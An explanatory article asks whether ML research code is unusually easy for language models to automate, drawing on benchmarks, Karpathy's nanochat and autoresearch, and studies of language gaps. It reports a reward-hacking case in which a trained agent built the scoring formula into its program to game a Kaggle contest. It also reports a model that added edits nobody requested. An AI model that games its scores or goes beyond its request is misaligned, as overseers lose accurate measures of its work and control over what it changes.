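# Is machine learning research code unusually easy for language models to automate?

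## What is ML research code, and what could make it easy to automate?

Machine learning (ML) research code is the software people use to build, train, test and study ML models. It ranges from a hundred lines of Python that one researcher writes in an afternoon and deletes a week later to software that runs on thousands of chips for months to train a single model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly write this code, usually as agents that run commands, edit files and act on the results over many steps.

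AI companies want to take this much further. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei says some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. Many forecasters think fully automated AI research would speed up AI progress enormously, since each better model could help to build the next. Part of their case rests on the claim that language models handle ML code especially well. How plausible this is depends a good deal on the kind of ML code.

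### The parts of the stack

Most experiments begin as a Python script that uses PyTorch, a free library of ready-made parts for neural networks. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the script feeds a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. PyTorch then automatically calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter slightly to lower the loss. The script makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Each update is a step, and a plot of the loss against the number of steps is called a loss curve.

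In a typical task at this level, a researcher replaces a language model's attention, which relates each word to the words before it, with a sparse version that uses only some of those words. The researcher then trains a small model with each version and compares their training curves. Owen (2024, *Automation of AI R&D*) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about a test of this sort. Five predicted that an AI able to do similar work would significantly accelerate research.

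The arithmetic runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. PyTorch comes with kernels for common operations, and engineers write their own when a new operation has none or the standard one is too slow. For example, they might fuse two operations into a single kernel so that the intermediate results stay in the chip's small, fast memory instead of passing through the slower main memory. The fused kernel should produce the same output as the separate kernels, up to rounding, in less time.

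Distributed training means training one model on many chips that must exchange data and stay synchronized. Nanochat is a small example. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote its code, about 8,000 lines, to cover every stage of building a simple ChatGPT clone. Eight GPUs work on different examples, so each computes different gradients, and they have to combine these or their copies of the model will diverge. PyTorch has a standard wrapper for this, but Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had replaced it with his own routine inside the optimizer, the code that updates the parameters. At a large company, the work also includes allocating compute, writing scripts to submit and monitor jobs, and tracking down network and hardware faults.

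Training runs can also go wrong. If the loss falls smoothly for two days and then shoots up, the cause might be a corrupt batch of data, an update that is too large, a failing chip or a mistake in the code that combines the gradients. An engineer has to reproduce the fault, trace it and repair it while expensive chips sit idle. Silent errors are harder to notice, because the program keeps running but its results are wrong or worse. For instance, if test examples have leaked into the training data, the results look excellent but are misleading.

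### Where the code sits in AI R&D

Writing code is one part of AI R&D, which is all the work of developing better AI systems. The research institute Epoch AI has tried to list the rest. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows its name from a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, and it sorts over sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same scheme and glosses the phases roughly as follows:

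| Phase | Work |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Experiment scripts, kernels and distributed training code all belong to Build. Rescuing a live run falls under Run, and working out what a strange curve means falls under Analyze. A model could therefore write flawless code and leave the choice of experiments exactly where it was. (At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents produce.)

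Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where it adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything, while at 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also says that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

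The build stage matters so much because it takes so long. Epoch AI's web summary of Owen's interviews describes forming hypotheses as fast and implementing them as time-consuming, and calls both crucial. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that by about 2029 agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments, which could cover half or more of their own work. Another regarded a productivity gain of 20 to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists look closer to right so far, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

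### Five properties that could make code easy to automate

Training-data coverage is how much public text and code resembling a task a model saw in training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so it picks up a common pattern much more firmly than a rare one. In use, its first guess then tends to be the standard solution, and for a standard task that is the right one. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, came close to isolating the effect by posing the same problems in nine programming languages:

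| Languages | Public repositories on GitHub, per language | Hard problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

These scores come from four models from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps between the ranges are more informative than the levels, which are out of date. The highest score in the middle range is close to the highest for Python and Java, which suggests that added coverage helps most where there is almost none.

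Heavy coverage in the training data can also mislead models. When Karpathy tried the agents of autumn 2025 on nanochat, they kept suggesting PyTorch's standard wrapper and misread the routine he had written instead. He attributed this to their memory of how people usually do things, and judged them "not very good at code that has never been written before". By June 2026, he was writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", in a comment on the model Claude Fable 5 that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. He was describing software in general, and unusual training code may still be harder for agents.

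An automatic score is a number or test result that a program computes, without human judgement, to measure how good a solution is. Scores help in training because reinforcement learning has a model make many attempts at a task and updates it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for this kind of practice: the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts efficiently, and some automated process can reward each one. Scores also help after training, because an agent can write twenty versions of a solution, score them all and keep the best without supervision.

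The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score shows how much better one solution is than another. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, which Wei supports by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of them are easy to check. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check struggle to become popular, so his sample is biased toward his conclusion.

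ML code seems to suit Wei's last condition well because every training run produces a loss, which is a continuous number. Ordinary software relies largely on unit tests, small checks that a program either passes or fails. Those tests can also be poor. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), most training data for software agents comes from automated pipelines whose unit tests nobody has checked for quality.

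However, an agent can raise its score without achieving what the score's designers wanted to measure, which is called reward hacking. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model on contests from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. In one contest, the agent had to pick out the words in a tweet that carry its sentiment. It eventually wrote a program that included the scoring formula and searched the test tweets for the phrase that scored best, without using any machine learning.

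Feedback cost is the time, compute and money it takes to learn whether a change worked. On this measure ML code looks worse than most software, because a unit test often finishes in seconds and a training run can last for months. An agent that has to wait for training runs can try fewer ideas. Yang and colleagues worked out how differences in run time also distort reinforcement learning. Suppose a model picks program x with probability π(x), and x takes time Δt to run. In a training period of length T, the model collects about π(x) · T/Δt samples of x. A program that finishes in a minute produces sixty times as many samples as an equally likely one that takes an hour, so the model drifts toward quick programs even where slow ones score better. In one text-classification contest, the agent settled on a simple linear model that ran in under a second, although slower programs did better.

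Yang and colleagues multiplied each update by Δt, which cancels the bias. They also gave partial credit for milestones such as loading the data, so that a nearly finished program scored higher than one that crashed immediately. With these changes, a model of 3 billion parameters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, by an average of 22% over 12 contests, all chosen from those in which the small model could already produce a valid entry. A year later, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) penalized running time directly. Its relative reward is r − ρδ, where r is the program's score, δ its running time and ρ an estimate of the usual reward per unit of time. Within a fixed time budget, this method did 19.2% better than ordinary reinforcement learning on MLE-Bench, a collection of Kaggle contests, and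 85.7% better on NanoGPT, a task built around a small language model. Better methods can evidently reduce the handicap in training, but they don't shorten a month-long run.

A task's context is the material an agent must take in before it can act, such as files, conventions and the results of earlier runs. Models perform worse when their input is crowded. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites a test in which a strong model's score on long software tasks fell from 29% to 3% as its input window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Long inputs also slow down each practice attempt in training. Small research repositories have an advantage because there is less to take in. Karpathy, for example, could paste his entire repository into a single prompt.

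The amount of code may matter less, though, than the difficulty of finding the right place in it. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) told agents where to make the edit and varied only how the surrounding code was presented. Agents resolved as many real software issues with compressed context as with whole files, using a third of the tokens. Written guidance about a repository made no statistically significant difference to agents' success rates in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) attributes near-misses to faulty implementation rather than missing facts. All of this evidence comes from ordinary software, where most of what an agent needs is somewhere in the files. Owen's interviewees noted that many details of distributed training never appear in training data, but were unsure how serious an obstacle that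 is.

The last property is how much harm an error does. If a bad script crashes after two minutes, an agent can read the error message and try again, so a modest success rate is good enough. A bad change to a large training system can waste weeks of computation on thousands of chips. Owen's interviewees rated reliability as less crucial in debugging, where a fix is easy to verify, than in monitoring training runs. Unnoticed errors are worse because they accumulate. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time gets all twenty right only about 36% of the time. Unnoticed errors also do damage when a model is being trained, since a program that contains one can earn a high score, training the model to repeat the error.

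### Easy compared with what?

The claim that ML research code is unusually easy to automate is a comparison with other software, such as web applications, compilers or databases. A fair comparison would test the same model on tasks that take a skilled person about the same time and are checked equally strictly. This is hard to arrange because ML test tasks tend to be small and come with a score. Epoch AI warns that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Comparing coding with thinking up research ideas cannot show that ML code is easier to automate than other code.

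The answer also depends on whether one measures success rate, human time saved or progress gained. Success rate is the share of tasks that a model completes to some standard, so it depends on the standard chosen. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) tried six models on its own real work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Human time saved is the time a person would need to do the task, minus the time people take to write the request, steer the agent and check the result. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Progress gained is how much sooner better AI systems arrive, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. OpenAI cautions that it is uncertain how the amount of code its teams produce relates to research progress.

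One reason why time saved on code need not turn into equal progress is arithmetic. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, gives the overall speed-up S of a process when only one part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. If a roast dinner needs 30 minutes of chopping and then 90 minutes in the oven, f for the chopping is 0.25. A food processor that chops ten times faster cuts the chopping to 3 minutes and the whole job from 120 minutes to 93, so the overall speed-up S is about 1.29. Even instant chopping would leave the 90 minutes in the oven, so S cannot exceed 1.33.

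## How much does it help that the code is in Python and PyTorch?

Nearly all ML research code is in Python, and most of it uses PyTorch. Public Python code is abundant, which is the simplest reason to expect language models to write ML research code well. Their training text contains the standard data loader and training loop thousands of times, along with the error messages that people post on forums and the answers they get. Developers can also build far more practice tasks for reinforcement learning in a popular language. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) collected tasks in 13 less common languages. The automated pipeline from *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) produced only 6 working tasks in Kotlin, 2 in Scala and 9 in Swift. Extending the pipeline raised those counts to 86, 78 and 54.

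In their comparison of nine languages, Giagnorio and colleagues found that models fail almost completely when a language has almost no public code. However, they tested the models on predefined programming problems, while most professional programming consists of changing an existing project.

### The gap between Python and other languages

Most tests of this kind copy the design of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. Each task comes with the change a programmer made to resolve it. The agent gets the request and the code from before that change. A program then runs the project's own tests on the agent's version. The agent must pass the tests that failed before the programmer's change and passed after it, without breaking those that passed both before and after.

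*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the design to 2,132 tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, because the existing tests covered little besides Python. LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench*, a leaderboard with only six models, has a best score of 52.7% on the tasks outside Python. *SWE-rebench V2* allows a more direct comparison, since one pipeline collected 60 tasks in each language and the same models attempted them:

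| Model | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1% | 15.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 26.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini | 25.6% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.3% | 12.2% |

On average, these models solved about 28% of the Python tasks and 14% of the Go tasks. The sample is small, at sixty tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two languages overlap for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, whose intervals are 24 to 48% in Python and 7 to 23% in Go. Go is a popular language with plenty of public code, so a lack of training data is unlikely to explain a twofold gap on its own.

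Some of the gap may come from the tests. When Dobrovolskii and colleagues had a language model review 364 tasks that the *SWE-rebench V2* pipeline had produced in 13 languages, it found at least one fault in 328 of them. In 300 tasks, the hidden tests required undocumented functions or exact outputs, so an agent could write a correct solution and still fail. The review was probably too severe. A stricter version with three models also rejected 7 of 14 tasks that human engineers considered sound. But when Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired the tests for 63 tasks without changing the descriptions, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's existing solutions that passed rose from 29% to 67%, a larger difference than the one between Python and Go. If faulty tests are more common in one language than in another, models will seem worse at that language than they are.

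Scores in languages other than Python have since risen a lot. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects, and SWE-bench lists its languages as C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores of 89.1% for that model and 89.5% for Claude Opus 5. By November, LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6%.

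Claude Fable 5 has the best pair of scores for comparing Python with other languages. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes Anthropic's June 2026 system card, lists 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of expert-reviewed Python tasks, and 92.2% on the multilingual set. Anthropic's September card lists 86.6% for the same model on the multilingual set. Python's lead in mid-2026 was therefore about 3 to 8 percentage points, though nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. Fable 5.2 scores 96.6% on the multilingual set, so Python could now be ahead by 3.4 points at most. The gap has almost closed for repairs to well-known projects in widely used languages, although a test on which models solve nearly everything can't measure a gap well.

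The gap between Python and other languages has not closed everywhere. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and Tokumasu (2026) gave agents a bug report and had them write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed. The 1,963 tasks cover the same eight languages as *Multi-SWE-bench*. All four agent systems they tried, including Codex and Claude Code, had a higher success rate in Python than across all languages together, whichever model they used. The success rate was particularly low in C++. One possible reason is training-data coverage. Another is that a C++ project has to compile before any test can run, which gives an agent more ways to fail.

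The amount of public code has surprisingly little visible effect on how well models do in less common languages. The final version of *Longtail-SWE* has 202 tasks, of which Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% at the first attempt and GPT 6.1 Sol 78.4%. None of the tasks are in Python, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues removed many of the easy ones, so these scores can't be used to measure a gap with Python. Still, both models solved every task in Erlang, a language that engineers at Ericsson created for telephone exchanges, and more than 92% in Haskell, which is mostly popular with academics and enthusiasts. They solved only 64 to 78% in Swift and Kotlin, the main languages for iPhone and Android apps. If the amount of public code determined performance, the order should be the reverse. The results can't rank the languages reliably, with 12 to 27 tasks in each, but there is no sign in them that a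 model needs as much code as Python has to be competent in a language.

Progress between model generations suggests the same thing. Qwen 3.6 27B solved 16.7% of these tasks, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model of the same size, solved 42.7%. The task selection worked against the newer model, because Dobrovolskii and colleagues had used it to decide which tasks were too easy. The amount of public Haskell and Swift code can't have grown much between the two releases, so most of the gain probably came from better training and from general programming skill that carries over between languages.

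All these benchmarks compare languages, and they contain very little ML research code. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Of these, 850 come from Django (a web framework), 386 from SymPy (an algebra library), and 229 from scikit-learn (a library of standard ML methods). A high score in Python is therefore mostly evidence of skill with code for websites and general-purpose libraries. A model can write excellent Python and still get PyTorch's own conventions wrong, such as those about array dimensions and which operations pass on gradients.

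### When the familiar answer is the wrong one

Libraries change, and a model's training data mixes code written for different versions. Code for an old version stays online for years, so the data can contain more of it than code for the current version long after the change. Other changes come too late to be in the data. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in June, so it can get information about a library released in August only during a task. When Karpathy tried agents on nanochat in 2025, one of his complaints was that they kept using deprecated functions, which are still in a library but due to be removed.

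How much this matters depends on whether the older code stops with an error or keeps running with a different result. In early 2025, PyTorch changed the function that loads saved models so that, by default, it rejects files containing arbitrary Python objects. An older script may now stop with an error message that explains the problem, and an agent can fix it in a minute. A change in FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels, was harder to notice. Version 2.1 changed how the software aligns the causal mask, which stops a model from looking at later words, when the two sequences it compares have different lengths. Code written for the earlier version still runs, but in those cases it computes something else.

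Version drift is a smaller problem for an agent with access to the machine than for a chatbot that answers from memory, because the agent can check which version is installed, read the library's source code and run a small example. But the agent still has to recognize that something may have changed, and it has little reason to question a pattern that appears thousands of times in its training data.

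Models also reproduce common habits when a researcher wants something uncommon. Besides pushing the standard PyTorch wrapper, the agents Karpathy tried kept adding code to catch errors he didn't expect. He thought they were trying to turn nanochat into production software, when he wanted short code that relied on a few known assumptions.

A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 still sometimes did more than it was asked to do. Anthropic tested it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks written from scratch so that no model could have seen the solutions, and it scored 67.4%. In some of the failures, the model had added things the task didn't require, such as input checks and exceptions, and the hidden tests rejected code that Anthropic considers as good as the reference solution or more rigorous. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks that penalizes any edit outside the scope of the request, the model did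 best at medium effort, scoring 63.6% on the extended version. At higher effort, it got more of the tasks right but also made more small changes that nobody had requested, such as adding a comment in a neighboring file. Telling it to be brief reduced these changes.

An extra safeguard that would be harmless or even welcome in most software can do harm in an experiment, because comparing two versions of a model is only informative if they differ in one respect. Suppose an agent implements sparse attention and also adds gradient clipping, a common way to limit the size of each update, to the sparse version only. The researcher can then no longer tell how much of the difference between the two loss curves came from sparse attention. Code that catches an error and continues can also hide a corrupt batch that the researcher needed to know about.

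### Nanochat and the argument from novelty

When Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, he said the code was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times but found them "net unhelpful". He guessed that "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution", meaning that it was too different from most of the code the models were trained on.

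The work took Karpathy a little over a month. He preferred autocomplete, where he went to the right place in the code, typed a few letters and let a model finish the line, so the structure of the program was still up to him. He used models more freely for two parts. One was the code that generates a report, which is routine and not critical. The other was a faster Rust version of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. He was fairly new to the Rust language, but there is a lot of public Rust code, he fully understood his Python version, and he had tests to check the new one against.

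In their conversation that month, Patel pointed out that the usual story about a rapid takeoff, in which perhaps a million copies of a model look for small improvements to AI in parallel, becomes less plausible if models are unusually bad at this kind of code. Karpathy agreed. He said that code nobody has written before is "what we're trying to achieve when we're building these models", and gave models' weakness at it as a reason why he expects progress to take longer than many of his colleagues do.

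The argument is that models write code well to the extent that it resembles code they have seen, but research means building things that nobody has built. Models would therefore be weakest at the code on which AI progress depends, however good they become at building websites. This would reverse the usual claim about ML research code, since the familiarity of Python and PyTorch would help only with the parts that don't matter to that progress.

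Nanochat is an awkward example of the second premise. It is a teaching project, and Patel asked why the models struggled when its architectural tweaks were already in published papers and perhaps in public repositories. Karpathy answered that the models knew about these techniques but couldn't fully fit them into his repository, with its style and particular assumptions. By his account, the difficulty came from the unusual way the repository arranged familiar ideas. A large AI company's private training system has much more code arranged in unusual ways. This version of the argument therefore applies to any large codebase developed in private, whether or not it is used for research.

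Most of the code in a new experiment is also standard. In the sparse-attention experiment, the researcher can reuse existing code to load the data, update the parameters, save the model, measure the loss and draw the curves. The new part might be one or two functions, and even these combine familiar operations such as matrix multiplications. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, removed 85 functions that carried the core logic of four ML papers. On average, the functions were 26 lines long and contained about 16 calls to other functions. The value of the whole experiment depends on getting this short piece of code right. A language model's familiarity with Python and PyTorch can therefore save a researcher most of the typing but still leave the part that needs the most care.

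The first premise was a fair description of the agents of 2025, but it has weakened since. One indication is progress on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own specialized work in fields from biology to earth science, where public examples are much scarcer than for websites. Claude Fable 5 solved 24.7% of the tasks, and about three months later Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52.6%. Engineers have also used agents to rewrite very large programs in Rust, and Karpathy himself later had agents run experiments on nanochat's training code in a project called autoresearch. A better test of the argument, though, is whether models can write code for new methods.

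### Code for new methods

Several groups have tested this by taking a published method, hiding its code and having a model write it again from the description. In AutoExperiment, by Kim and colleagues, the agent gets a paper with the numerical results removed, the paper's code with one or more functions missing, and the commands that run the experiments. It has to fill in the functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the original code's. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, 50 actions and one dollar.

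*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of papers. Twenty-six researchers selected papers published at leading conferences since 2023 whose official code ran correctly. They wrote 102 tasks, each requiring anything from a few functions to a whole class, which groups data and functions together. A test runs the original code and the model's code with the same random seed, so that random choices match, and compares the outputs. Earlier collections such as ResearchCodeBench also test the code of new methods, but RECODE-H adds up to ten rounds of feedback. At the lowest level of feedback, the agent learns only that its code failed and can read the error log. Higher levels add a description of the error, an explanation of its cause and advice on fixing it, and the top level includes the correct code. A language model, o4-mini, gave this feedback, playing the role of the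 researcher.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had also planned to use methods from recent papers in *MLAlgo-Bench*, but no model produced a working implementation in their trials. They attributed this to papers being too abstract and leaving out details. They switched to 121 established algorithms, from random forests to variants of the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), and wrote a detailed description of each. For another 97 tasks, taken from Kaggle contests, the model had to turn a summary of a top-five competitor's solution into a complete program.

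| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model had to write | Best score at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoExperiment | 85 | One missing function from a paper's code | 36.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| MLAlgo-Bench, algorithms | 121 | An established algorithm from a detailed description | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MLAlgo-Bench, Kaggle | 97 | A whole program from a competitor's outline | 21.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
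| RECODE-H | 102 | Functions or classes for a recent method | 29.4% without feedback, 71.6% with the fullest (GPT-5) |

These scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and 2025. The pattern of failures is more useful because it shows how much of the difficulty came from novelty.

The results of Wang and colleagues only partly support the argument from novelty. Models did much better on established algorithms than on methods from papers, as we would expect if novelty were the obstacle. But the established algorithms also came with much fuller descriptions, so we can't tell whether the models struggled with the papers' methods because they were new or because they were vaguely explained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed on more than half of a list that includes some of the most thoroughly documented algorithms in ML. Having seen an algorithm many times was evidently not enough for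 the model to rebuild it from scratch to a given specification.

AutoExperiment shows how quickly small weaknesses compound when a model has to fill in more than one missing function. The best pass rate fell from 36.5% with one function missing to 9.6% with two, and with five missing, most models passed almost nothing. Much of this drop, which Kim and colleagues call precipitous, is what multiplying probabilities would produce. If a model gets one function right 36.5% of the time, and its chances on two functions are independent, it gets both right about 13% of the time. Only the remaining drop from 13% to 9.6% needs another explanation, such as the difficulty of making two new functions work together. For the same reason, improving a model's success rate on single functions raises its pass rate proportionally more when many functions are missing.

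The same experiments suggest that running the code mattered as much as knowing the pattern. The agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the single-function tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and 35.3% when it could choose what to do next and so debug its own code. It also did fairly well on these tasks without access to the paper, so it could often work out from the surrounding code what the missing function had to do. The paper mattered more when more functions were missing.

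In RECODE-H, most failures came from misreading the paper or from gaps in knowledge of the field, and few came from faulty syntax or code that didn't fit the repository. Miao and colleagues found that even a brief description of the error nearly doubled success rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 10.8% without feedback to 70.6% with the fullest feedback, which brought it almost level with GPT-5 after starting far behind. This suggests that the weaker model largely lacked information that somebody else could supply. The fullest feedback contains the answer, though, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 still failed on more than a quarter of the tasks after up to ten rounds, which recalls Karpathy's complaint that the models knew a technique but couldn't fit it into his code.

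Tests based on papers may understate how useful agents are in real research, because a researcher inventing a method knows what the paper would have left out and can answer an agent's questions. But the tests are also easier than real research in one way, because every task has a correct version to compare against, and the builders have checked that this version works. With a new method, nobody knows beforehand what the output should be, and a poor result can mean either that the idea is bad or that the code is wrong.

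New scores on these benchmarks would also be hard to interpret. The papers and their code are public, so a model from late 2026 may have trained on the functions it has to write. This is especially likely for the four papers in AutoExperiment, because Kim and colleagues chose work that other researchers had already replicated.

Newer benchmarks use much longer tasks. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering and research projects, including training a language model to play a puzzle game, and the strongest models often spend close to 20 hours on one. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32. Two years earlier, models had struggled to write a single algorithm from a full description. The weakness Karpathy found in 2025 therefore looks more like a limit of the agents at that time than a permanent difficulty with new code.

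## How much does an automatic score help?

In October 2025, Karpathy found coding agents of little use for writing nanochat. Five months later, he left one alone for two days with a simplified version of nanochat's training code, and it made training faster. Better models probably explain part of the change. The task was also easier, because the agent only had to lower a number that a program could compute after five minutes of training, instead of writing code that suited Karpathy's taste.

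### One file, one GPU, one number

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has only three files that matter. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It must not edit prepare.py, because that file loads the data and computes the score. The human edits program.md, a page of instructions in plain English.

The agent edits train.py to try an idea, such as a higher learning rate (which makes every update larger) or a different attention pattern. It then trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and checks the validation loss, which is the loss on text the model hasn't trained on. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old version and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

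The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model usually learns more from each step but completes fewer steps in five minutes, so it scores better only if the extra learning per step outweighs the lost steps. However, the best settings for one type of GPU may not be the best for another. Karpathy measures the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the unseen text. Unlike ordinary loss, which is averaged per token, this measure does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

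The technology site VentureBeat reported that the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that in the two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had thought the code was already well tuned, but some of the changes corrected his own oversights.

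About 97% of the agent's experiments produced no improvement. This hardly mattered, because each failure took a few minutes on one GPU and none of Karpathy's time.

The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* shows that training to GPT-2 level took 2.76 hours in early February 2026 and 2.02 hours a month later, after a switch to a different dataset. The switch saved 27%, more than twice the 11% saved by the agent's 20 changes combined. The agent couldn't have made this switch because the rules of autoresearch don't allow it to change the data.

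### Is it more than automatic tuning?

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, software that AI companies have used for years to find good model designs and settings by trial and error. Kahn reports that Karpathy called these older methods far weaker than a language model, which can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the two approaches against each other on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from train.py. These are numbers that somebody chooses before training, such as the learning rates and the number of layers. Classical tuning programs searched for the best combination of the 14, while some of the language models could rewrite the whole script. Every method got 24 hours of GPU time, three times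 over with different random seeds. Lower scores are better:

| Method | What it could change | Best score (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Karpathy's starting settings) | Nothing | about 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, choosing settings | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, editing code | The whole script | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | The whole script | 0.9770 |
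| TPE, a classical tuner | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a classical tuner | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 |

TPE, a tuning method from 2011, tracks which settings have worked well and badly and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.0002, but the standard deviation between runs was about ten times as large, so the difference is meaningless. On this task, a frontier model of early 2026 with complete freedom to rewrite the program did about as well as TPE did by adjusting 14 settings. The critics were largely right about the kind of improvement the loop produced at that time.

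The agent did have some advantages. TPE needs a person to choose the search range for each setting, while an agent can start without one. Code written by Opus 4.6 ran out of memory in 5% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE and 56% for random search. The best method was a hybrid in which a classical tuner proposed every trial, but on 30% of them the language model was given the tuner's internal statistics and could override the proposal. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the two have complementary strengths, since a language model can draw on knowledge of what tends to work in a Transformer but has trouble keeping track of hundreds of earlier results.

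The comparison measured only GPU time and left out the time and cost of running the language models. It also can't show what a newer model would do with the same freedom.

### Agents against people

Comparisons between agents and human researchers have produced very different results. RE-Bench (2024) had agents and more than 60 human experts attempt the same seven automatically scored research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The 2024 agents could write and test a solution much faster than a person, but they improved much less with additional time.

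Scores on MLE-Bench have risen steeply since it came out in 2024. The benchmark has 75 Kaggle contests, and an agent succeeds at one if its entry would have won a medal against the original human competitors. *AI R&D Automation*, a web summary of progress in the field, gives a success rate of 16.9% for OpenAI's o1 when the benchmark was released and 64.4% for an agent using Gemini 3 in February 2026.

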